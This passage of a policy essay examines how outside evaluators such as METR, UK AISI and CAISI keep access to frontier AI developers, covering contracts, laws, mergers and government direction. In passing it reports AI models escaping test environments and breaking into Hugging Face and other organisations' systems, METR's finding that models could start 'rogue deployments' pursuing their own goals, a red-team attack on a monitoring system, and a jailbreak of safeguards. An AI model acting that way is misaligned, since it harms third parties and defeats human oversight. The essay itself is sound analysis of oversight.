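METR's record is the best evidence against the suspicion that friendship softens its reports. In May 2026, months before Gyges wrote, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was low and said the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other things, it criticised the size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. A reviewer who only wanted to please friends would be unlikely to have written this, though it doesn't prove that METR has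 never held back, since outsiders can't see the criticisms it decided not to make.

Embedding evaluators in an AI company could further weaken their independence. Six evaluators who work alongside Anthropic's staff for a year will make friends there, whatever ties they had at the start. Legal authority doesn't prevent this. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim of Columbia University, found that the bank's supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating the evaluators every year or so would help, as would bringing in a second organisation with different funders.

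#### Too few staff

METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, and Gyges thinks only a small fraction of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands, so Gyges concludes that METR couldn't even record what Anthropic does, let alone check it.

The numbers since then mostly support this premise. Six people, about a sixth of METR's staff, now work in one company, and METR also has obligations at OpenAI. The November assessment took about 28 person-weeks to answer a single broad question, roughly nine times as much work as METR's March pilot.

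Bank supervision suggests that adding staff would not stop evaluators from missing large problems if they are looking elsewhere. In 2012, about 110 government examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but the bank still lost more than $6 billion on trades by one office. *The New York Times* reported at the time that no examiners were stationed there. Even six people can find something important if they ask the right question. METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports, for example, took very few people.

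METR can use its $71 million to hire more staff, and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Charnock and colleagues expect broad assessments to need several organisations, because no single team will have all the necessary skills. For now, though, METR can investigate a few chosen questions at Anthropic but can't supervise the company as a whole, and neither organisation has shown otherwise.

#### Revocable authority

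METR's staff know that Anthropic could make them leave, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision. Gyges calls this the least serious of the objections, but it may be the hardest to answer. Gyges thinks Anthropic should at least have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

METR partly agrees. It said in its November report that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. In its earlier note on GPT-5.6 Sol, it told the public not to rely on that evaluation as formal oversight. Gyges's sharpest complaint therefore applies more to Amodei's comparison with banking than to anything METR has claimed for itself.

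Anthropic's conduct so far gives no sign that it punishes criticism. METR criticized Anthropic's risk report in May, and by October METR staff had desks in Anthropic's building. One case is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic had just made a public promise that would have been embarrassing to break. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering who funds them, what they can see and how they stay independent. Such a scheme could meet the objection, but a proposal from the company being evaluated does not change the power Anthropic now has over METR.

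The objection is strongest if evaluators must be able to stop a company, because METR can't delay a release, fine Anthropic or compel anyone to answer a question. It is weaker if they only have to tell outsiders something the company would have preferred to leave unsaid, which METR has now done several times.

Gyges adds that societies allow industries to regulate themselves mostly in entertainment, where government control would threaten free speech, as with age ratings for films and video games. Nuclear power is a partial exception. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect its members' plants. But those inspectors work alongside a government regulator that can order a plant to shut down, and METR has no such regulator alongside it at Anthropic.

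## What keeps access in place when a company changes

METR has desks at Anthropic because Anthropic's current leaders want it there, but a later chief executive or new owner might not. An evaluator has continuity of access if it can test a developer's next model on terms at least as good as the last ones, even after the company's owners, leaders or priorities change. The terms include time, depth, information and freedom to publish, so a developer that cuts an evaluator's time from three weeks to three days has broken continuity even if it still allows testing.

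Even a small risk of losing access at each release adds up. If a developer is 90% likely to renew an evaluator's access each time, the chance that access lasts through eight releases is only about 43% (0.9⁸). A leading developer may make eight releases in little more than a year.

### Habit, promise, policy, contract and law

The table ranks five things that can support access, from the easiest to remove to the hardest.

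| Support | Who can end it | Notice | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Whoever arranges access, or nobody in particular if it lapses | None | The evaluator, informally |
| Public promise | The chief executive | None | Staff, customers and the press |
| Company policy | The company, by amending it | Usually none before the change | The board and staff; sometimes a state attorney general |
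| Contract | Either party, as the contract allows, or both together | Whatever the contract sets | The evaluator, in court |
| Law | Legislators or a court | Usually months | A regulator or attorney general |

The ranking covers only how hard each support is to remove. A weak support can still provide more access than a strong one, because a law may require very little access while a friendly developer offers a lot.

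Policies on outside testing give companies a lot of discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote three. Anthropic's policy has outsiders conduct evaluations "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's uses the same phrase, and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". A new chief executive could stop outside testing without changing the wording of any of these policies.

A policy is harder to drop if the law requires the company to follow it. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it. They can change the framework, but they have to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. California could enforce a promise of outside testing much more easily if it were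 in the first document than if it were only in the second.

A contract can also protect access less than its place in the table suggests. The non-disclosure agreement that METR signed for GPT-5.6 Sol is a contract, but such agreements restrict what the evaluator can reveal and don't oblige the developer to share its next model. A contract that protects access has to state what the evaluator will get and for how long. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on this before the work starts, partly so that a developer can't restrict access once an evaluator has found something worrying.

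### METR's access since 2023

METR's history shows that past access does little to secure future access. In the first half of 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. It then seems to have had no special access to an unreleased model for about a year, until at least May 2024. Some other outside groups had better access in that period. In February 2024, for example, Google gave several of them a few weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn down its safety filters.

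Access can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. During METR's early work with Anthropic, the company was rebuilding the systems that served its models, and the contacts on both sides kept changing. Keeping an unreleased model running for an outsider took substantial engineering work. A merger or reorganisation would cause the same trouble on a larger scale, even under an owner who liked METR.

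METR was testing an unreleased OpenAI model again by September 2024, and its access has deepened since. In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic had shared unredacted drafts of the report with METR. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a later exercise, in early 2026, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would pursue their own goals inside the company.

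Continuity depends on the evaluator's staff as well as the developer's. The three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring system in March 2026 produced a 26-page report. Anthropic received the full report, and some METR staff received a redacted version (METR, 2026). Much of what METR learned probably stayed with the one employee who did the work, so METR could have lost it if that person had left.

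Evaluators' right to publish has also strengthened quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed on 20 October that Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expected different terms in future. Sixteen days later, METR published its report on the pace of Anthropic's research under terms that allowed redactions but no veto.

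UK AISI's access shrank when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from its pre-release testing. Since 2024, outside evaluators have gained much more access overall than they have lost. But developers chose nearly every gain and loss, and they could withdraw access they granted in a few weeks just as quickly.

### Restructurings, mergers and listings

METR kept its access to OpenAI's models after OpenAI restructured. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven days later, and in 2026 the two still had the same informal understanding about publication. These dates don't show whether the old contract carried over or the two sides signed a new one.

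The restructuring was also an easy test of whether access would last, because it kept the same chief executive and largely the same staff, and nobody involved had an obvious reason to shut METR out. As part of the deal, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a safety committee with the power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The committee could act on an evaluator's warning, but its power doesn't give outsiders a right to test models.

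xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025 and with SpaceX in February 2026. METR's four-company exercise took place around the time of the second merger, but xAI wasn't one of the four, so the exercise can't show what the merger did to outside access. Elon Musk has since expressed general support for embedded evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues, which is weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to host them.

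METR's access at OpenAI had dried up months before the company's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Its access had also dried up at Anthropic, which had no such crisis. The turmoil at the top of OpenAI is therefore an unlikely explanation for METR's lean year.

Outside evaluators' access may be harder to keep when a company lists its stock. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that in late September 2026, Anthropic's prospectus for a listing leaked and Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Public shareholders could press a company to release models faster. A listed developer would have more reason to describe outside tests accurately, because investors could sue if it didn't. But it could still stop the tests, and if it disclosed that, shareholders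 would have nothing to sue over.

Anthropic has some protection against shareholder pressure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can over time appoint a majority of the board. This makes new investors less likely to force METR out. The trust doesn't protect METR's access if the trustees or the directors they choose decide that METR is no longer worth the trouble.

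### Suspensions after the incidents of 2026

Developers may also suspend testing because the tests have caused harm. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic got out of their test environments. The OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues describe how a configuration mistake let an internal Meta model reach the internet. Anthropic had left machines used in its cybersecurity tests connected to the internet, and its models broke into the production systems of three organisations.

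OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These suspensions were reasonable. A pause like OpenAI's delays an outside test but needn't weaken it, provided the developer postpones the release by the same amount. If a developer extended a ban on internet access to outside testers, they could still measure how well a model writes code or answers biology questions, but they would have to use a simulation to study its behaviour on the open web, and models have become good at recognising simulations.

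Evaluators gained access in the months after the first incidents. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed to extra visits beyond the two days they had planned. In September, the two chief executives then made their pledges about embedded evaluators. A company under public suspicion has a strong reason to let outsiders in, but that reason weakens as the public loses interest.

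### Two White House pledges

In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models' security before release. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press reported that independent experts would do part of this testing, but that the companies didn't say who would audit them or hold them to account. A company could keep the promise by hiring a few experts of its own choice, so METR's lean year, which began at about the same time, doesn't prove that anyone broke it.

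President Trump and six companies signed a second pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control they agreed to:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
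- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed

This is more specific than the 2023 pledge, particularly because it gives outsiders a way to reach the board. But the outsider's task is to assess the company's controls, and a company could arrange that assessment without letting anyone test a new model before release. It could also replace a demanding evaluator with an easier one and still keep its word.

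The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Dario Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law.

Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's access two weeks later. But Amodei had already committed the company to embedded evaluators before the signing, so the Accord probably added little in that case. It may matter more at a company whose leaders hadn't planned to invite evaluators.

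### What the law requires

Laws could make outsiders' access to models much harder to withdraw, but only if they require companies to have outsiders evaluate a model before release. Most of the new laws instead require disclosure or an audit. A company can meet a duty to disclose outside testing by reporting that there was none. An audit gives an outsider access to records that show whether the company followed its own rules, which the auditor may be able to check without prompting the model.

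| Rule | Outside tests before release | Outside audit of the company | Disclosure of outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Required, with two exceptions | Not required | To the EU's AI Office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 | Public |
| California SB 53 | Not required | Not required | Public |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Not required | Not required | Public |

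#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code comes closest to requiring companies to give outside evaluators access. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, companies that sign must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their riskiest models, in addition to the companies' own tests.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. This is sensible for minor updates, but the developer is the first to judge how similar the two models are. Larch's staff, who thought their ten days of extra training were routine, might have claimed this exception in good faith. The other exception applies if the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is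 acceptable.

The Code doesn't protect any particular evaluator. A new owner could replace METR with a different qualified organisation for each release, and each would have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

Companies also don't have to sign the Code, and Meta declined to when it came out in 2025. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attack, but it doesn't require outside evaluators, and developers can show that they comply without following the Code. A new owner who disliked Appendix 3.5 could therefore leave the Code and accept closer questioning from the Commission.

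#### Illinois, California and New York

The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

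According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audits do not start until 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. From then on, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's safety framework requirements.

The developer has to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If Larch committed to outside tests of every major model, the auditor could report that it had skipped one, but a commitment to test only "as appropriate" would leave the auditor little to check. Because the audit is annual, several models could also reach the public between one audit and the next.

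Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely tracking California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, with the audit among its main additions. All three rely on disclosure, requiring a large developer to publish a report with each new model that states how far third-party evaluators were involved. If a company that had always named METR and UK AISI released a model with no outside testers, it would have to disclose that, but it wouldn't have to find any.

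An evaluator that lost access couldn't use these laws to get it back. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and both Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits. California also leaves civil penalties to its attorney general, although employees there can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

Mandatory testing can be weak as well. One proposed federal framework would require CAISI to test models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release and that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline.

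### If a new owner bought Larch

Suppose Larch has signed a contract promising its evaluator access to every major model until the end of 2028. On 1 March a larger company, Alder, takes over Larch. Alder's managers think outside tests slow releases and want to end them without breaking the law. The evaluator's lawyers had foreseen this and put four protective terms in the contract.

| Term | What it preserves | How Alder could get round it |
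|---|---|---|
| The contract binds any successor | The duty to give access after a sale | License the models and hire the staff without buying the company |
| 90 days' notice before access ends | Time to finish current tests | Release the next model after the 90 days |
| Larch keeps every tested checkpoint for two years | Comparisons with later models | Withhold the later models until release |
| The evaluator may announce that access has ended | Public knowledge of the change | Keep a token amount of access |

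Access depends first on the form of the deal. If Alder buys Larch's shares, Larch remains the same legal person and still owes the evaluator access. If Alder buys only the weights and computers, the contract may stay with Larch, which no longer makes anything. To prevent this, the successor clause forbids Larch to sell its models to a buyer who won't take on the contract. But the clause binds only Larch, so if Larch sells anyway, the evaluator may have only a claim against a company with no assets.

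Alder might not need to buy anything. In March 2024, Microsoft licensed the models of Inflection, one of the seven companies that had signed the White House pledge the year before, and hired most of its staff. Inflection continued to exist, so a contract with an evaluator could have remained in force while the people who built the models worked elsewhere. To cover such a deal, Larch's contract would have to mention exclusive licences and mass transfers of staff as well as sales.

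Alder can easily wait out the notice period. If it gives notice on the day of the takeover, access ends on 30 May. Larch's next model is due on 15 June, so the evaluator might see an early checkpoint but not the final one. A better clause would keep access open until the evaluator had finished testing every model whose training began before the notice expired. Alder could then avoid the tests only by delaying its next training run, which would probably cost it far more than the tests.

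Once the public could use the June model, the old checkpoints would let the evaluator compare it with its predecessor. The checkpoints would be more useful if Alder published a commitment to their weights, which would stop it from substituting another version. Alder could still delete the checkpoints and pay damages. A neutral company could hold copies to guard against that, but someone could then steal them from that company too.

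The right to announce the end of access is the hardest of the four to defeat, because the evaluator can use it without Alder's cooperation. It has to remain in force after the contract ends. The contract also has to define "ended" carefully, or Alder could offer three days with a heavily filtered model and claim that access was continuing. The clause could apply whenever access fell below a fixed minimum, such as 20 working days with a helpful-only variant. Charnock and colleagues discuss a similar minimum for reports, under which a developer could block the findings but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the work.

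Even with better drafting, Alder could break the contract. A nonprofit that loses access has no lost profits to claim, and courts are reluctant to force two organisations to work together for years. An agreed payment for each model withheld would help if it were large enough to matter to Alder. Alder could also persuade the evaluator to cancel the contract, perhaps by offering access to a different product. Giving a second evaluator its own right to enforce the terms would make that harder.

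The takeover could also add a legal duty to have a yearly audit, which applies to large developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts companies under common control as affiliates. If affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold for large developers, as it does in California, a small developer could become a large one when a rich company buys it. But Alder could rewrite Larch's framework before the audit to leave out any promise of outside tests, and the auditor would then find that Larch had complied with it.

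### The case for keeping access voluntary

Developers and some evaluators have good arguments against writing access arrangements into law. Testing methods change so fast that a statute could protect the wrong kind of access. A law written in 2023 might have guaranteed a week with a black-box API, and evaluators would now be trying to get more than that. Under voluntary arrangements, evaluators went from that level of access to having desks inside the company in about three years.

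A developer may also share more with someone it can ask to leave. Documents it gives to an evaluator can come out later in a lawsuit, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, and a company legally required to share them might have its lawyers read every page and then hand over the minimum. The developer also has to be able to cut off access immediately if someone steals an evaluator's credentials, as happened with METR's API key. And if the law required every developer to host a team like METR's, there wouldn't be enough qualified evaluators.

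A developer can withdraw voluntary access exactly when outsiders most need it. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to commission occasional reviews when they expect good results. An owner who knew that the next model was dangerous, or who was racing a competitor to release it, would have the strongest reason to end access. A long record of access under calmer conditions is weak evidence of what that owner would do. Providing access also takes staff time and causes delays for careful developers, and a rival that lets nobody in avoids both.

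Legislators could meet most of the practical objections, which concern the details of access, by leaving those details out of the law. They could require large developers to contract with at least one qualified evaluator to test every major model before release, and let the two parties agree on the methods. The contract could allow the developer to suspend access immediately for a security problem, provided it restored access or brought in another evaluator within, say, two weeks and postponed any release until then. The shortage of evaluators is a better argument for starting with the few largest developers than for having no requirement.

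Until such a law exists, a developer that means to keep its promises can put them in a binding contract. It would lose little by doing so while its leaders still want outside tests, and the contract would start to matter if they changed their minds or were replaced.

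## Access when a government directs or owns the developer

A contract can protect an evaluator's access if a company like Alder buys Larch. It offers much less protection if the government buys Larch or officials tell it whom to work with, because a government can change the law behind a contract or punish a company for honouring it.

State involvement with a developer has four levels. The first is voluntary testing, in which a government body tests models by agreement with the developer. The second is informal direction, in which officials ask the developer, without a legal order, to delay a release or leave out a tester. The third is part ownership, and the fourth is nationalisation, in which the state owns and runs the whole company.

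| Degree | Who grants access | Who may publish | Do foreign and non-profit evaluators stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer | The government for its own tests, others as their contracts allow | If the developer wants them |
| Informal direction | The developer, once it knows what officials want | The same people, though officials may discourage them | Non-profits probably, foreign bodies only if officials don't object |
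| Part ownership | The managers, unless the state's shares carry special powers | As before, but the state now profits from good news | Probably, unless the state uses its powers against them |
| Full nationalisation | A government agency | The agency, within secrecy law | Only if the agency lets them in |

A government can also issue binding orders under existing law, whether or not it owns part of the company. In May and June 2026, the US government used voluntary testing, informal direction and a binding order.

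### The May agreements and the June executive order

On 5 May 2026, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies taking part. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

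This is better access than many private evaluators get. But the announcement describes the tests as a way to improve products and inform the government, and doesn't commit CAISI to publishing its findings.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the versions (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while the signed order gives it up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the consultations.

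The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. Federal agencies develop classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of AI models, and a threshold for concern.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, and a model that does so becomes a "covered frontier model".
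3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order allows at most thirty days for testing, so a two-day test would also satisfy it. The benchmarks cover only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control. Nondisclosure terms apply to the government's access, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The public may therefore never learn that anyone tested a model or that it crossed the threshold.

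The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch mistakes. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it didn't disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In October, the Federation of American Scientists still found no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

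The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the procedure. Outsiders can't interpret a statement that a model has been through federal review unless they know how long the tests last and what happens after a bad result.

### Restricted releases in June

The executive order's section on frontier models doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for AI models, but it leaves the government's other legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

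On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government directive barring every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, says the directive came as a private "is-informed" letter from the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, apparently after a jailbreak and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

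The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The US government and UK AISI had helped attack those safeguards before launch, in a campaign totaling thousands of hours. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the new evidence outweighed that work because the government didn't publish the evidence.

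Read literally, the ban covered UK AISI's British staff and any foreign citizen working for METR or another American non-profit. An evaluator could have suddenly lost part of its team even if it kept its agreement with Anthropic.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes these customers as approved by the administration. OpenAI called them partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", but confirmed that it had limited the release at the government's request. It also said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default.

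The export controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey, and the limits on GPT-5.6 about a week later. A White House official then told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that no permission for a release "is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing. OpenAI had held back a finished product because officials asked it to, which is a clear case of informal direction even if the official described the law correctly. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with no law or process behind them.

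According to Quartz (2026), CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. METR, a non-profit evaluator, also tested the model and published its findings, so in this case the government's involvement restricted customers' access but did not keep METR out.

### The dispute over UK AISI

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations on 1 September without submitting it to UK AISI for pre-release testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible. Britain's Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic and others.

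On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

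But UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September, the week it was released. Either the US review of Astra had already finished or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. It isn't clear when the White House first made it, though, so Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 on its own initiative.

The European Union also had trouble getting access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks and still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

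The American request had a reasonable purpose. If a new model can find flaws in government networks, the government will want to repair them before more people get the model. But if evaluators test in turn, the second can be left with too little time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 35 days before release. If the US government takes its full 30 days first, UK AISI gets five days. If the two test at the same time, each can have the EU Code's 20 working days. Developers have often given UK AISI about a week, so even a short delay could leave it no time to test before release.

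The administration reportedly dropped the request 17 days after it became public. The *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies had confirmed this when Reuters published.

The reversal permits developers to share their models but doesn't require them to. OpenAI has continued working with UK AISI, which on 1 December published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The institute could hardly have run these tests without OpenAI's help. It is unclear from the publication whether the tests came before the model's release, and they provide no evidence about Anthropic, which released Mythos 5.2 in November.

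Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the British government can't count on this access for long, and called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A White House office would find it harder to suspend a published agreement between governments than to phone a company and have it end access, though a later administration could still withdraw from the agreement.

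### CAISSI and the White House

The American testing centre has also become less stable. In the spring, the administration reportedly pushed out the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. The centre, renamed CAISSI, has had no permanent director since, and the head of its parent institute also runs it. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

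In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in *The Information* that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had made the request about UK AISI. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre six months earlier.

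The Associated Press followed with a fuller account on 8 November. Two former officials told it that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The article, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement, it mentioned Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from outside advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership".

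Critics fear that officials could alter or play down CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others think that moving closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. CAISSI already answers to a cabinet secretary, so the move matters less than it would for an independent agency. The informality is more worrying, because a formal instruction to change a report leaves a record that Congress can request, while a conversation with a White House aide may not.

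No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a CAISI finding. But if the centre doesn't publish its findings, outsiders can't detect a softened one by comparing it with METR's or UK AISI's. The centre did assess at least one Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, after the model's release in June, and lists the assessment among its public news.

CAISSI's official tasks also conflict with each other. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center has to test American models for dangers, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help ensure US dominance of international standards. A report that an American model was dangerous could give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it. The United States has separated such tasks before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and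 regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s, when Congress gave regulation to a new agency.

### What the Pentagon's designation shows

Officials' requests carry more weight when the officials can also punish a company. In March 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). Such a label can bar a company's products from military work, including work by other contractors.

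Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). In August, a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation under another law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

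The case shows how much a developer can lose by refusing a government, though it did not involve outside evaluators and there is no sign that anyone threatened Anthropic with a similar penalty over UK AISI. A developer gains little from letting a foreign government test its model for a week. If officials who influence its contracts and export licences ask it not to, it has a strong incentive to agree, even when the request isn't legally binding.

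The majority's reasoning could also affect what evaluators see. If the developer's control over a model counts as a risk, a military customer may insist on a version that the developer can't monitor or update. Evaluators who had tested the commercial version would then know little about the military version's safeguards.

### A public stake in the developers

Governments could gain influence by owning shares. In July, the *Financial Times* reported that Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

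Such a stake would give the government a financial interest in favourable test results. If a developer were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, and a report that cut the company's value by a twentieth would cost the public fund $2.5 billion, or 250 times CAISI's annual budget. However, the government already shares in developers' success through the 21% corporate tax on their profits. A stake in every leading developer would give it no reason to favour one over another, though it might make bad news about the whole industry less welcome.

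A government's control over a company depends more on the rights attached to its shares than on how many it holds. When the US government agreed to take almost 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025, it got no board seat and no special right to information. In the same year it took a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in Larch could let officials veto which evaluators Larch admits, or it could require Larch to admit some evaluators and let them publish.

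### If the state nationalised Larch

No government has nationalised a leading AI developer, so any account of how that would affect outside evaluation is hypothetical. Suppose Congress buys Larch and puts it under the Energy Department, which also oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories.

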